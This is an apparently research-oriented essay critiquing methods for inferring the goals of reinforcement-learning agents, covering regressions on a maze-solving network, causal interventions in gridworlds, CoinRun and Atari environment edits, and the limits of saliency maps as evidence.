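The 0.7-point loss in accuracy from dropping the straight-line distance also needs an error estimate. Over 5,239 mazes, it is a net difference of about 37 correct predictions. The models with and without the distance were tested on the same mazes, so the uncertainty depends on how often their predictions disagree. If they disagree in 4% of mazes, or about 210, the standard error of the net difference is √210, or about 14, and a difference of 37 would be hard to attribute to chance. If they disagree in 10% of mazes, the standard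 error is about 23, and the difference could plausibly be chance. The team did not report how often the models disagreed.

Grietzer and Turner are unsure about the straight-line distance mainly because dropping it did not reduce accuracy in the second batch of runs. This surprised them, because their other qualitative results recurred. Mini and colleagues say only that their conclusions held on another dataset, and they leave out this result. Someone who read only their paper would therefore think the evidence for visual proximity was more consistent than it was.

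The second batch does not rule out an effect of straight-line distance. A small effect could easily raise accuracy by 0.7 points in one sample and not at all in another. The coefficient might also still have been negative in the second batch, since accuracy only changes when a prediction crosses the cutoff of one half. But this batch is the closest thing to a fresh test of the three-feature model, and straight-line distance did not improve accuracy in it.

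### Thirteen networks

Langosco and colleagues trained fifteen versions of the maze network, each with cheese in a top-right region of a different size, from a single square to 15 × 15. Mini and colleagues repeated the three-feature regression on thirteen of them, leaving out the two with the smallest regions because those networks did not pursue cheese outside the top-right 5 × 5 squares.

| Distance | Negative | Zero | Positive | Range of coefficients |
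|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision square to cheese, path | 13 | 0 | 0 | −1.606 to −0.276 |
| Cheese to corner, straight line | 13 | 0 | 0 | −2.286 to −1.212 |
| Decision square to cheese, straight line | 9 | 3 | 1 | −0.745 to +0.150 |

The coefficient for path distance keeps the same sign in every network, as does the coefficient for the distance from the cheese to the corner. This is much better evidence of a general pattern than agreement across any number of splits of one network's data. The coefficient for the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese is less consistent. The L1 penalty removed this variable in three networks, and in two others its coefficient was closer to zero than −0.05.

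Even so, nine of the ten nonzero coefficients are negative. If either sign were equally likely, at least nine of the ten would be negative about 1% of the time. The individual values are very imprecise because each regression used only about 550 mazes. The paper describes sampling 10,000 maze seeds for every network, which should have left about ten times as many. The standard error of this coefficient is probably around 0.3, enough to produce several zeros and a positive value even if the true coefficient were the same in every regression.

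The network from the main analysis is also in this comparison, and it illustrates multicollinearity. Its coefficients for path distance and straight-line distance to the cheese were −0.577 and −0.516 in the full sample, and −0.348 and −0.745 in the smaller one. Both pairs sum to −1.093. The exact match is a coincidence, but when features are correlated, the data typically determine the sum of their coefficients much more precisely than the individual coefficients.

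### Curved relationships

In the comments under the first post, Vivek Hebbar asked why the distance from the cheese to the corner was so important, since a convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere in the picture. The team replied that the same reasoning would make the mouse's tendency to go towards the top right surprising too. The network also has a fully connected layer near its output, which can treat different parts of the picture differently.

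A third participant suggested that the other influences might be non-linear and that the distance to the corner was only the best available approximation to them. The participant had misread which feature Hebbar meant and withdrew the suggestion for the distance from the cheese to the corner, but still thought it was plausible for the odd positive coefficient. One of the researchers replied that they were confident the cheese's distance from the corner had a real effect, but not confident that the network used that exact measurement.

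Monte MacDiarmid, another member of the team, then posted the heatmaps of success by cheese position. He grouped positions into 5 × 5 blocks. The block with the fewest mazes had 35, so its success rate could be off by about eight percentage points by chance. He also noted that the plots were not direct evidence of causation.

A logistic regression with a single linear term for a feature cannot fit a success rate that is perfect inside the training region and declines outside it. If a second feature is correlated with the first and can correct the prediction where the fit is poor, it will receive a nonzero coefficient whether or not the policy responds to it.

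How much this matters depends partly on which mazes were in the sample, and the two accounts differ. Grietzer and Turner describe removing only the mazes without a decision square, which left 5,239 of 10,000. Mini and colleagues describe also removing mazes with cheese in the 5 × 5 region, but report the same 5,239. The second filter should have removed some mazes, because MacDiarmid's heatmaps cover only mazes with decision squares and still include cheese in that region. One of the descriptions must therefore be wrong. If Grietzer and Turner's is correct, the sample included mazes where the mouse always succeeds, which would have strengthened the apparent effect of the distance from the cheese to the corner.

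### Long paths and wrong steps

Path distance also has a problem, because a longer path gives the mouse more chances to fail after it has turned towards the cheese. If each step carries a 2% risk of failure, as in the earlier example, the mouse completes a path of n steps with probability 0.98ⁿ, which is 82% for ten steps and 45% for forty.

This would appear in the regression as a negative coefficient. Between ten and forty steps, the log-odds fall from 1.5 to −0.2, or about 0.057 per step. If the standard deviation of path distance in the sample were ten steps, wrong steps alone would produce a coefficient of about −0.57, almost the same as the −0.577 in the three-feature model. The true standard deviation and error rate are unknown, and the mouse can often recover from a wrong step, so the real contribution is probably smaller. It could still matter, though, and the regression can't distinguish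 it from a reluctance to go after distant cheese.

The same process could also create a false effect of straight-line distance. In this example, each extra step lowers the log-odds by about 0.15 between five and ten steps, but by less than 0.05 between twenty and forty. Straight-line distance probably also changes quickly with path distance at first and then levels off, because long paths wind about and no two squares in a 25 × 25 grid can be more than 34 apart in a straight line. A regression with a constant slope for path distance could therefore fit the curve in the log-odds by giving straight-line distance a negative coefficient, even if the mouse ignored straight-line distance when choosing. All thirteen networks ran in mazes from the same generator, so their mostly negative coefficients do not rule out this explanation.

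### A better regression

The most useful change would be to predict the network's action probabilities at the decision square instead of whether the mouse reached the cheese. The regression could predict the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of stepping towards the cheese and the probability of stepping towards the corner. Later wrong steps cannot affect this ratio. For another experiment in the first post, the team had already computed the probability of stepping towards the cheese at the decision square in 100 mazes, but a regression would need thousands of mazes.

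Mini and colleagues use a different correction for path length elsewhere in the paper. Their normalised path probability is the geometric mean of the action probabilities along a route:

P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

If every correct step has a probability of 0.98, P is 0.98 for a route of any length. P works less well for a route with one decisive fork. Suppose the mouse takes the branch to the cheese 10% of the time and every other correct step 99% of the time. P is then 0.79 on a ten-step route but 0.93 on a forty-step route, even though the mouse's preference at the fork is the same. Route length does not distort the probabilities at the decision square in this way.

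The model should also allow for a curved effect of path distance, for example by including its logarithm, and control for the size of the maze and the length of the path from the decision square to the corner. If the coefficient for straight-line distance remained negative, the case for visual proximity would be considerably stronger.

Shard theory also calls for an interaction term, which is the product of two other features. If the pull of the cheese is strongest when it is close to both the mouse and the corner, as in training, then the effect of one distance should depend on the other. The published regressions only add the distances together, so an extra step lowers the log-odds by the same amount wherever the cheese is. They can show that several distances help to predict the outcome, but they do not test whether the effect of one depends on another.

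Multicollinearity is easier to avoid here than in most fields because the maze generator can produce hundreds of thousands of mazes, and measuring distances in them does not require running the policy. A researcher could keep only a set in which path distance and straight-line distance are nearly uncorrelated, which would bring their inflation factors close to 1. The researcher would have to fix the features and the test before looking at the policy's choices in those mazes. Turner had proposed the straight-line test in advance, but the team settled on the exact features only after comparing many regressions on the same runs.

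## Changing one feature of the environment at a time

The generator produces few mazes that separate one distance from another, but a researcher with a maze editor can build two mazes that differ in one distance and match in the rest. If the policy chooses differently in the two mazes, something in the edit caused the difference. Grietzer and Turner tried this in 2023, and the results are the main reason they trust the effect of path distance more than their regressions alone would justify.

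### Moving the walls

They moved walls so that the mouse had to take more steps from the decision square to the cheese. Blocking a corridor and opening a detour is enough. The cheese, the decision square and the top-right corner stayed where they were, so the straight-line distances between them did not change. The route from the decision square to the corner can stay the same too, because it shares no squares with the branch to the cheese.

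Lengthening the path reliably lowered the probability that the mouse would step towards the cheese. Grietzer and Turner read this probability from the network's output at the decision square, so wrong steps later on the path cannot explain the effect. The size of the maze cannot explain it either, because the edit leaves the size unchanged.

This is good evidence that path length influences the policy, although Grietzer and Turner describe their experience with such edits as extensive but not rigorous. They do not report how many mazes they edited or how far the probability fell. A detour also tends to add turns and change the pattern of walls near the cheese, and the policy might be responding to either. A useful control would be to move the same number of walls without changing the path length.

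The team also changed the distance between the cheese and the corner, and the policy's choices again changed as expected. The remaining distance, the straight line from the decision square to the cheese, was harder to test. Changing it while keeping the path length fixed requires moving one of the landmarks. Moving the cheese usually also changes its distance from the corner, which has the largest effect in the regression.

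Suppose the corner of a 25 × 25 maze is at (24, 24) and the decision square is at (12, 12). Cheese at (12, 8) and cheese at (4, 24) are both 20 squares from the corner. They are 4 and 14.4 squares from the decision square, and a path of 20 steps can reach either. But the path has to wind in the first maze and run almost directly in the second, so the walls must differ over a large area. The cheese also lies below the decision square in the first maze and above it to the left in the second. If the policy chose differently in the two mazes, any of these changes could be the reason.

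Grietzer and Turner call their experience with this edit "mixed and limited", with results that were often suggestive but hard to interpret. A program could generate thousands of such pairs and vary the incidental differences at random, so that they averaged out. They don't average out over a few hand-made pairs, and the case for visual proximity remains about as weak as it was after the regressions.

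### Arrows on every square

To see how an edit affects the policy in the rest of the maze, the team used arrow plots. They placed the mouse on each open square in turn, ran the network once, and drew an arrow with these components:

x = P(right) − P(left)
y = P(up) − P(down)

If the probabilities are 0.6 for right, 0.1 for left, 0.1 for up, 0.05 for down and 0.15 for staying put, the arrow is (0.5, 0.05). It points almost directly to the right and is half the maximum length.

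The policy has no memory, so the mouse's next move does not depend on how it reached a square. The action probabilities on every square therefore completely describe the policy's behaviour in that maze. The arrows lose some of this information because they reduce five probabilities to two numbers. An arrow of zero length may mean that the mouse will stay put, or that it is equally likely to go left or right. If the cheese is to the left of the decision square and the corner is to the right, a policy evenly divided between them would produce the same arrow as one that stays put, so the maze edits rely on the probabilities at that square.

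Arrow plots can also show whether the policy's preference changes as the mouse moves, which data from the decision square alone cannot. In one maze that Mini and colleagues plotted, the arrows lead to the cheese from nearby squares and towards the top right from everywhere else. The arrows stop short of the corner, so "going to the corner" only approximately describes what the policy does when it ignores the cheese.

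Mini and colleagues also moved the cheese to each square of a maze in turn and calculated the normalised probability that the mouse would walk straight to it. Moving the cheese affected where the mouse went more than any change they made inside the network. The position of the cheese therefore causally influences the mouse's route, even though the mouse often ignores the cheese.

### A simulator and a causal model

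In 2021, Déletang and colleagues at DeepMind set out a general method for experiments of this kind. They treated trained agents as black boxes in small gridworlds and combined a simulator with a formal model of cause and effect.

In the simulator, one random seed controls all the chance events in the agent and the world, so the same seed always reproduces the same rollout. An analyst can rewind to any step, alter the seed, state, observation or action, and resume the simulation from there. The original and altered rollouts are identical until that step, so any later difference comes from the change.

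The other component is a structural causal model, a set of equations that gives each variable as a function of its direct causes and some random input. In the team's first experiment, the agent walks up a T-shaped maze whose floor is either grass or sand. A reward pill lies at the end of one arm, and reaching either end finishes the episode. Let F be the floor, R the location of the pill and T the end that the agent chooses. An unobserved factor C, such as the program that builds the mazes, determines which floor goes with which pill location. The model is

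F = f_F(C, U_F)
R = f_R(C, U_R)
T = f_T(F, R, U_T)

where the U terms stand for chance. Observing that the pill is on the left means selecting the rollouts in which R = left and leaving the equations alone. Those rollouts will also share a floor type, because C influences both. The operation do(R = left) deletes the equation for R and replaces it with the constant "left". The floor still follows its own equation, so it no longer carries any information about the pill.

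### Grass and sand

The team trained one agent on only two of the four combinations of floor and pill location, so the floor always indicated where the pill was. They trained another agent on all four. They then put each agent in mazes with the usual pairing, moved the pill to the other arm in a random half, and recorded which end the agent reached. In a separate test, they set the floor at random.

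| Query | Agent trained on two combinations | Agent trained on all four |
|---|---|---|
| Goes left when the pill is seen on the left | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Goes right when the pill is seen on the right | 98.7% | 99.6% |
| Goes left after do(pill = left) | 53.6% | 99.6% |
| Goes right after do(pill = right) | 47.3% | 99.6% |
| Goes left after do(floor = grass) | 99.6% | 51.5% |
| Goes right after do(floor = sand) | 98.7% | 49.7% |

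In the first two rows, the agents are almost indistinguishable. Once the pill moves independently of the floor, the agent trained on two combinations finds it only about half the time. The last two rows show that the floor almost completely predicts this agent's choice of arm, so it is not guessing. It succeeds about half the time because the floor indicates the correct arm in about half the mazes.

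The paper is inconsistent about which floor went with which arm. According to the text, during this agent's training the pill was on the left when the floor was sand and on the right when it was grass. But the table shows the agent going left on grass and right on sand, which would have made it miss the pill nearly every time in the mazes the text describes. The memory experiment later in the paper also pairs grass with left and sand with right. The text most likely swaps the floor labels, which does not affect the conclusion.

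The team calculated the effect of moving the pill with the adjustment formula. The ordinary conditional probability is

P(T = left | R = left) = Σ_f P(T = left | F = f, R = left) × P(F = f | R = left)

and the probability under intervention is

P(T = left | do(R = left)) = Σ_f P(T = left | F = f, R = left) × P(F = f)

where each sum runs over the two floors. The formulas differ only in how they weight the floors. In the original mazes, a pill on the left always comes with grass, so grass has a weight of 1 and the answer is 99.6%. Under intervention, each floor has a weight of about one half. The agent goes left 99.6% of the time on grass and about 1.3% of the time on sand, which gives 0.5 × 0.996 + 0.5 × 0.013, or 50.5%. The published figures of 53.6% and 47.3% are slightly different, probably because the sampled mazes were not split exactly evenly. If 53% of them had grass, the formula would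 give 53.4% and 46.6%.

This adjustment works because C can influence the agent's choice only through the floor and the pill. Once the floor is known, it makes no difference whether the pill was already there or a researcher put it there. If another hidden variable influenced both the pill and the choice, the formula would give the wrong answer.

The formula also needs the probability of going left when the pill is on the left and the floor is sand. This combination never occurs in the original mazes, so the analyst can't estimate the probability by watching the agents there. The team's software starts from a flat prior, which treats all probabilities as equally plausible before seeing any data, so its estimate for a combination with no data would be 50%. The formula would then return about 75% for both agents, although they behave completely differently. The analyst has to create the missing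 mazes by moving the pill and estimate the probability from new rollouts that start in them.

The same prior probably explains why 99.6% appears so often in the results. Déletang and colleagues used 1,000 rollouts, or about 250 for each combination of floor and pill. With no failures in 250 rollouts, a flat prior gives an estimate of 251/252, or 99.6%, so the figure is consistent with an agent that never failed. They did not calculate confidence intervals, and they warn that limited samples could lead an analyst to underestimate rare failures. Sampling error hardly matters for the main contrast in the table, since the standard error of a percentage near 50% is about 1.6 points with 1,000 rollouts.

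### Pushing agents and moving rewards

In another T-maze, a grass or sand tile at the start indicated which arm held the reward. The agent could see only one tile around itself, so the cue was out of sight by the time it reached the junction. An agent whose network had internal memory and one whose network had none both chose the correct arm at least 97.7% of the time.

The agent without memory used its position to preserve the information. It walked along the left or right side of the wide corridor depending on the cue, then turned according to which side it was on. The agent with memory walked on the same sides, so observation could not show whether it also relied on its position. The team therefore let each agent see the cue, waited three steps and pushed the agent to the opposite wall. The agent with memory still reached the correct end 99.6% of the time. The agent without memory did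 so 10.7% of the time after a grass cue and 0.4% after a sand cue.

We would learn little from giving the maze-solving mouse a similar push, because the arrow plot already shows what it will do from any square. A single plot would not be enough for an agent with memory, because its next move from a square can depend on what it saw earlier.

The team tested generalisation in a square room containing one reward. One agent had trained with the reward anywhere in the room, and another only with the reward in the southern quadrant. With the reward in the south, the agents succeeded 98.8% and 98.6% of the time, respectively. The agent with varied training did equally well when the team moved the reward elsewhere. The other agent's success rate fell to 71.1% in the west, 50.7% in the east and 23.0% in the north.

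Déletang and colleagues conclude that performance declines with distance from the southern quadrant. Distance cannot be the whole explanation, because east and west are equally far from the south, yet performance in them differs by 20 points. With about 250 rollouts in each quadrant, that gap is nearly five standard errors, too large to be sampling noise. It may be specific to one training run, since the team tested only one agent of each kind. They also recorded only whether the agent collected the reward, so its failures could be goal misgeneralisation or failures of capability.

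In a fourth experiment, a blue agent and a red agent stepped left or right at the same moment. One, the leader, chose at random, and the other copied it about 90% of the time. An observer could not tell which was the leader, because their steps matched equally often either way. The probability that blue was the leader therefore stayed at 50%.

The team then forced red to step left. If blue is the leader, it ignores this and goes left half the time. If blue is the imitator, it goes left about 90% of the time. The probability that blue is the leader is therefore 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.9), or about 36%, when it goes left, and 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or about 83%, when it goes right. The published values are 36.1% and 82.3%. A mismatch is much stronger evidence that blue leads than a match is that it imitates. About five matches in a row would bring the probability that blue leads down to 5%.

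Two further experiments examined the decision to fetch a key. In a room with a reward behind a door, two agents collected the reward 97.7% and 99.1% of the time. When the team closed the door, both picked up the key in 99.8% of episodes. When the team opened it, one agent still took the key 99.6% of the time but the other did so only 51.3% of the time, so only that agent's decision depended on whether the door was open.

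In the remaining experiment, an unknown agent takes a red pill from the room whose gate is open, and the analyst wants to know what it would have taken if the gate to an identical room had been open instead. Without access to the simulator, the team relied on two reference agents, one trained to collect red pills and one to collect green. Their model gave a 99.2% probability that the unknown agent would again have taken the red pill. A single rollout could not have supported this answer without the assumption that the unknown agent resembles one of the two reference agents.

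### Moving the coin

The CoinRun experiment of Langosco and colleagues (2022) has the same design as the grass-and-sand test but uses a more complicated game. When the team moved the coin to random accessible places, the agent kept running to the right, towards the end of the level, and still avoided enemies and obstacles.

An agent that ignored the coin would still hit it sometimes, because the coin would occasionally be in its way. The team estimated how often by making the coin invisible. The agent trained with the coin at the end of every level missed it somewhat less often than this estimate predicted, so the coin may have had some influence on its path, although far less than the direction of the level. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced how often the agent missed it, and doing so in more levels reduced this further.

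The team used a permeable wall to test whether the agent was heading for the wall itself. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran through it every time, so the true rate of exceptions is probably below 3%.

The team used the same two edits to test the critic, a part of the network that estimates future reward during training but does not choose actions. Across 950 images, adding or removing the coin made no discernible difference to the critic's estimates. In the levels with a permeable wall, the estimate was highest just to the left of the wall, but the agent kept running. An analyst who looked only at the critic would have wrongly concluded that the agent would stop at the wall.

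### Edit-based tests since 2025

Many game tests make the task harder, so a lower score could mean that the agent relied on a shortcut or that the new version is more difficult. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tried to avoid this ambiguity by making games easier. They created more than 224 variations of 33 Atari games. They had no access to the source code, so they changed values in memory while the games ran.

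Their best example is Pong, in which the agent and a computer-controlled opponent hit a ball back and forth. The opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so its position is a good guide to the ball's height. Delfosse and colleagues had earlier found that trained agents used it that way. In one variation, the opponent freezes whenever the ball is travelling towards the agent, but the ball's flight does not change. A player who tracks the ball should do just as well as before, but agents that had learned to use the opponent's position did worse.

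The team also had about 130 people play 15 of the games, first in the original version and then in a variation. People's scores rose in 13 games, fell slightly in one and clearly in another. Agents trained with IMPALA, the standard algorithm that handled the variations best, lost more than half their score in 10 of the 15. These figures exaggerate how often agents fail in general, because the researchers deliberately chose variations in which most agents did badly.

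Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents consistently rely on shortcuts. The Pong result supports this well because the edit targets a particular shortcut. Some other results are harder to interpret. In a variation of Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, all the cars stand still. This makes the game trivial for a person, but an agent that has only seen moving cars may do badly because the situation is unfamiliar. A lower score shows that the edit affected the agent, but it does not identify the feature the agent had been using or show that the agent was pursuing a different goal.

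A case study in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) has a similar problem. The author trained a decision-tree policy on a grid where the goal was always in the top-right corner and the lava never moved. When either was moved, the agent got stuck. The thesis presents this as goal misgeneralisation, but a stuck agent is better evidence of a capability failure. The study does show that reading the tree can help an analyst find a promising edit, since it had already suggested that the policy would fail.

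Brown and Young (2026) used a test that gives more information than a score. They put two objects in a maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 steps. They then fitted a rating for each object to each agent's choices, so that the sigmoid of the difference between two ratings was the probability of choosing the first object over the second. With 24 objects, 24 ratings must account for an agent's choices in 276 pairs. Ratings fitted to three-quarters of the data correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, although training had never required the agents to choose between these objects in any consistent way. Behaviour in unfamiliar mazes can therefore be orderly enough to study, at least for agents as simple as these.

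Results from a single pair of objects can still mislead. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 cases, which suggests that colour mattered more to it than shape. Brown and Young tested a much larger set of agents and objects and found that shape usually mattered more.

### Choosing an edit and reading the result

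An edit can only test a feature that someone has thought of. In the grass-and-sand maze, moving the pill showed that something else controlled the agent's choice, but not what. The floor was easy to suspect because it was the only other thing that varied. Déletang and colleagues acknowledge that the relevant feature will not always be so easy to guess, that their method takes a lot of work, and that they do not know how to automate it.

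*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* automates part of the search during training. It uses an adversary that repeatedly searches for environments with high regret, meaning that the agent's expected reward falls far short of the best possible. If the agent is following a stand-in for the goal, the adversary is rewarded for finding environments where pursuing the stand-in doesn't achieve the goal. Training in those environments reduced goal misgeneralisation. The same kind of search could suggest edits for testing a finished policy, though someone would still have to work out which feature caused the agent to fail.

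Even a well-chosen edit can change more than the analyst intended. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to open chests with keys, in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When they tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it collected far more keys than it could use. The game displays collected keys in the top-right corner of the screen, and the agent sometimes spent the rest of the episode trying to reach them there. Changing the number of keys in the maze had also changed what was on the screen, which contributed to the result.

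Déletang and colleagues note that variables must be logically independent for a researcher to set them in any combination. The pill and the floor meet this condition, but distances in a maze do not, since a path can never be shorter than the straight line between its ends. The instruction do(path distance = 20) is also incomplete, because there are many ways to build a path of 20 steps and the policy may respond to them differently. Its effect is well defined only once the researcher specifies how to redraw the walls.

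Changing one feature at a time can also miss an influence that depends on another feature. If cheese attracts the mouse only when the cheese is near the corner, shortening the path to cheese far from the corner might have no effect. To find such an interaction, a researcher would need four versions of each maze, with a short and a long path to cheese near the corner, and a short and a long path to cheese far from it.

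Finally, an edited environment may be very different from anything in training. The agent that followed the floor had never been in a maze where the floor and the pill disagreed. It followed the floor when they conflicted, but it might still go to the pill if the floor were neither grass nor sand. A maze with a plain floor would test this, though it would be unfamiliar in another way. There are also theoretical limits on how far results from some edits can predict behaviour under new ones.

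## Perturbing the image and dividing credit among inputs

When a policy takes images as input, researchers can look for influential features without guessing in advance which ones matter. They alter each part of the image in turn and measure how much the network's output changes. Unlike an environment edit, this leaves the game or maze unchanged. They usually present the result as a saliency map, a heatmap that is brightest where alterations changed the output most.

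### Blurring one patch at a time

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, developed a well-known version for agents that play Atari games from 80 × 80 pixel greyscale frames. To map one frame, they make a blurred copy of it, choose a pixel, and mix the copy into the original around that point:

Φ = I × (1 − M) + A × M

Here I is the original frame, A is the blurred copy, and M is a mask that is close to 1 at the chosen pixel and fades to 0 over the pixels around it. The multiplication is pixel by pixel, so the altered frame Φ is blurry in one small area and sharp elsewhere. The method blurs the area because a grey square would add edges and a colour that were not there before.

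Next they run the network on Φ and compare the result with its output for the original frame. They use the raw scores z that the network gives the actions just before it converts them into probabilities:

S = ½ Σ (z_original − z_altered)²

The sum runs over the actions. The researchers repeat the calculation at every fifth pixel in both directions, which takes 256 runs of the network, and enlarge the resulting 16 × 16 grid of values to cover the frame.

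S can be misleading, as an invented example shows. Suppose the maze mouse is at the decision square, with a score of 2 for going up, 1 for going right, and a negligible chance of taking any other action. It goes up 73% of the time. Blurring the cheese changes the scores to 1 and 2, so S is 1 and the chance of going up falls to 27%. Blurring a piece of wall raises both scores by one. S is again 1, but the probabilities do not change, because they depend only on the difference between the scores. The map would be equally bright in both places. It also would not show which action the cheese favoured, since squaring removes the sign.

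Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, found a related weakness in practice. They randomized the output-layer weights of four trained agents. This should greatly change any map that reflects the agent's decisions, but maps made with Greydanus and colleagues' method changed relatively little. When Huber and colleagues measured only the output for the chosen action, the maps depended much more on the learned weights. Replacing the blur with black made hardly any difference, so the fault was in how the method scores a change.

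The blurring method only requires sending the network altered pictures and reading its outputs. The same is true of object saliency, which covers a whole object with the background colour. Gradient methods calculate how fast the output changes with each pixel. They are quick, but they need access to the network's weights. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same blur as the blurring method but measures the change in a hidden layer, so it also needs access to the network's internals.

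### From bright spots to claims about behaviour

Greydanus and colleagues trained a Pong agent that won over 95% of its games, often with a shot its opponent could not return. As the ball approached, the map was bright around the agent's own paddle but not around the ball. They inferred that the agent was exploiting the predictability of the game and had overfitted to this opponent.

The inference is plausible, but the researchers blurred only the current frame and the agent had a memory, so the network could have computed the ball's position from earlier frames. Changing the ball's course in mid-flight would have been a more direct test.

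Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, checked how often researchers ran such tests. Of 90 papers, they found 11 that used saliency maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour, and they collected 46 claims from these. In all 46, the researchers treated bright areas as the things the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they went on to explain its behaviour. Only three claims had further experimental support. Eight of the claims, including the one about Pong, came from Greydanus and colleagues, and none of these eight had such support.

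Two of the supported claims came from researchers who suspected their agents had memorised a routine. They added a pellet beside a Ms. Pac-Man agent's usual route, and the agent went past without collecting it. They turned a triangle of enemy ships upside down in Space Invaders, and the agent kept shooting from the left, which no longer worked. The third claim was that a submarine agent had not learned to surface for oxygen. Further rollouts showed it died mainly of suffocation.

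Other claims were so vague that no experiment could have refuted them. One paper described a diver as "misunderstood as an enemy" by the agent, without explaining what the agent would have done differently if it had recognised the diver correctly.

### Three kinds of image change

Atrey and colleagues argue that saliency maps are hard to interpret partly because people draw conclusions about balls, enemies and tunnels from changes to pixels. They distinguish three classes of intervention:

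| Class | Pixels change | Game state changes | Concept of interest changes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Yes | No | No | Blurring a patch |
| Semantics-preserving | Yes | Yes | No | Reflecting a symmetrical scene |
| Fat-hand | Yes | Yes | Yes | Moving the player somewhere else |

Saliency methods mostly distort the image, for example by blurring it. The game could never produce a blurred frame, so the network's response to one may be a poor guide to what the agent does in play. A fat-hand intervention produces a possible game state but changes more than the researcher intended.

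Whether a perturbation is semantics-preserving or a fat-hand intervention depends on the claim being tested. Reflecting a maze from left to right preserves all distances between the cheese and the decision square, so it is semantics-preserving for a claim about those distances. But it also moves the cheese relative to the top-right corner of the image, so it is a fat-hand intervention for a claim about cheese near that corner.

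To make claims testable, Atrey and colleagues propose a template:

*X is salient ⇒ the agent has learned R, resulting in behaviour B*

X is a set of concepts, such as the bricks in a game, and R is a learned representation. A researcher changes the game state in a way that should not matter if the claim is true, then checks whether the salience of X follows. The template is useful because the researcher has to name a behaviour to fill it in. However, the claim that the policy has learned R is about mechanism, so a test on inputs and outputs can only count against it.

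### Tunnels in Breakout

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Strong agents often make a tunnel through the wall, and the ball then bounces above the wall and destroys many more bricks. Researchers commonly say that the agents aim at the tunnel, and the saliency maps are often bright there. In the template, the bricks are salient because the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel and so moves the paddle to send the ball towards it.

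Atrey and colleagues tested this with ToyBox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets researchers set the game state directly. They shifted the whole pattern of bricks sideways, including the tunnel. If the agent recognised tunnels, the bright area should have moved with the tunnel and stayed about as bright. Instead, the area became fainter when the tunnel moved left and brighter when the tunnel moved right. Because the paddle was on the right, they also moved the paddle and ball to the far left. In another test, they reflected the bricks with and without the paddle and ball. None of these versions restored the original pattern of salience.

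The brightness therefore depended on where the tunnel was, not just on whether there was one. This undermines the usual argument that the agent aims at tunnels, but it does not show that the agent fails to aim at them, because the team measured salience and not where the ball went. An agent might hit a tunnel on the left just as reliably if the map there was faint. Counting how often the ball entered the tunnel in each position would test this directly.

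### Scores and enemies in Amidar

Amidar is a game like Pac-Man in which the player has to cover a network of passages while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player. Atrey and colleagues' hypothesis was that the agent used the score as a guide to its route, and they changed the display in four ways:

- resetting it to zero every 5 to 20 steps
- replacing it with a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps
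- fixing it at one number between 0 and 200
- starting it at 3,000 and subtracting between 1 and 20 at every step

They averaged 50 runs of 1,000 steps for each change. All four changes altered the agent's reward, typically because the agent died early, but the salience of the score stayed close to its original pattern. With object saliency, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in salience ranged from 0.041 to 0.274, so even the strongest correlation accounts for less than 8% of the variance.

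The paper calls all but one of these correlations statistically insignificant, but its table shows p-values below 0.001 for three of the four. The p-values are also hard to interpret because they match a calculation that treats the 1,000 steps as independent, whereas consecutive steps of a game are closely related.

Atrey and colleagues rightly conclude that salience does not determine behaviour, since the map was much the same whether the agent played well or badly. But the map correctly suggested that the displayed score affected the policy, because changing the score did affect how the agent played. The map could not show how the agent used the score, or whether it merely did badly when the number was unfamiliar.

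In the other Amidar study, enemies seemed to become more salient as they approached the player, which suggested that the agent had learned to identify and avoid nearby enemies. The team recorded the distance and salience of five enemies over 1,000 frames, then moved salient enemies closer to the player or farther away. A negative correlation between distance and salience means that closer enemies were more salient.

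| Enemy | Object saliency, recorded | Object saliency, after moving | Blur saliency, recorded | Blur saliency, after moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.036 | −0.001 | −0.204 | −0.126 |
| 2 | −0.298 | 0.039 | −0.191 | 0.132 |
| 3 | 0.119 | −0.022 | −0.283 | −0.008 |
| 4 | −0.275 | −0.028 | −0.320 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.047 | −0.063 | −0.217 | 0.032 |

The value of −0.298 is probably a misprint for −0.030, which would fit the reported p-value of 0.35. If so, only one enemy has a sizeable correlation in the recorded object saliency.

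The authors report no correlation for blur saliency either, but all five recorded correlations are negative, and too large to be plausibly due to chance in a sample of that size if the frames were independent. The people watching the videos may therefore have noticed a real pattern. The pattern mostly disappeared when the team moved the enemies, which suggests that something other than distance produced it. This supports the authors' case for experiments better than their own summary does. However, the samples of moved enemies were smaller and could have been too small to reveal a weak effect.

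### Maps as a source of hypotheses

Atrey and colleagues still see a use for saliency maps as an exploratory tool, which can suggest an explanation but needs other evidence to support it. The best results from Greydanus and colleagues fit that role.

In one experiment, Greydanus and colleagues added "hint pixels" to the top of each frame, which encoded the move an expert agent would make. They trained some agents with these hints and control agents with random values in the same place. They could not tell the two kinds apart by watching them play, but the agents' saliency maps were clearly different in all three games tested.

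They then asked 31 students which of two Breakout agents had the more robust strategy. After watching ordinary videos, 35.5% chose the control agent, and 58.1% did after watching the same videos with saliency maps. No comparison group watched the ordinary videos twice, so some of the improvement may have come from a second look. The shortcut was also in a fixed place and easy to recognise. Still, a viewer who saw a bright patch there would know which part of the image to scramble next.

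Maps of a poorly performing Ms. Pac-Man agent suggested that it was not tracking the ghosts. This led the researchers to examine the reward, where they found no penalty for being caught by a ghost. They could check this directly, whether or not the maps were accurate.

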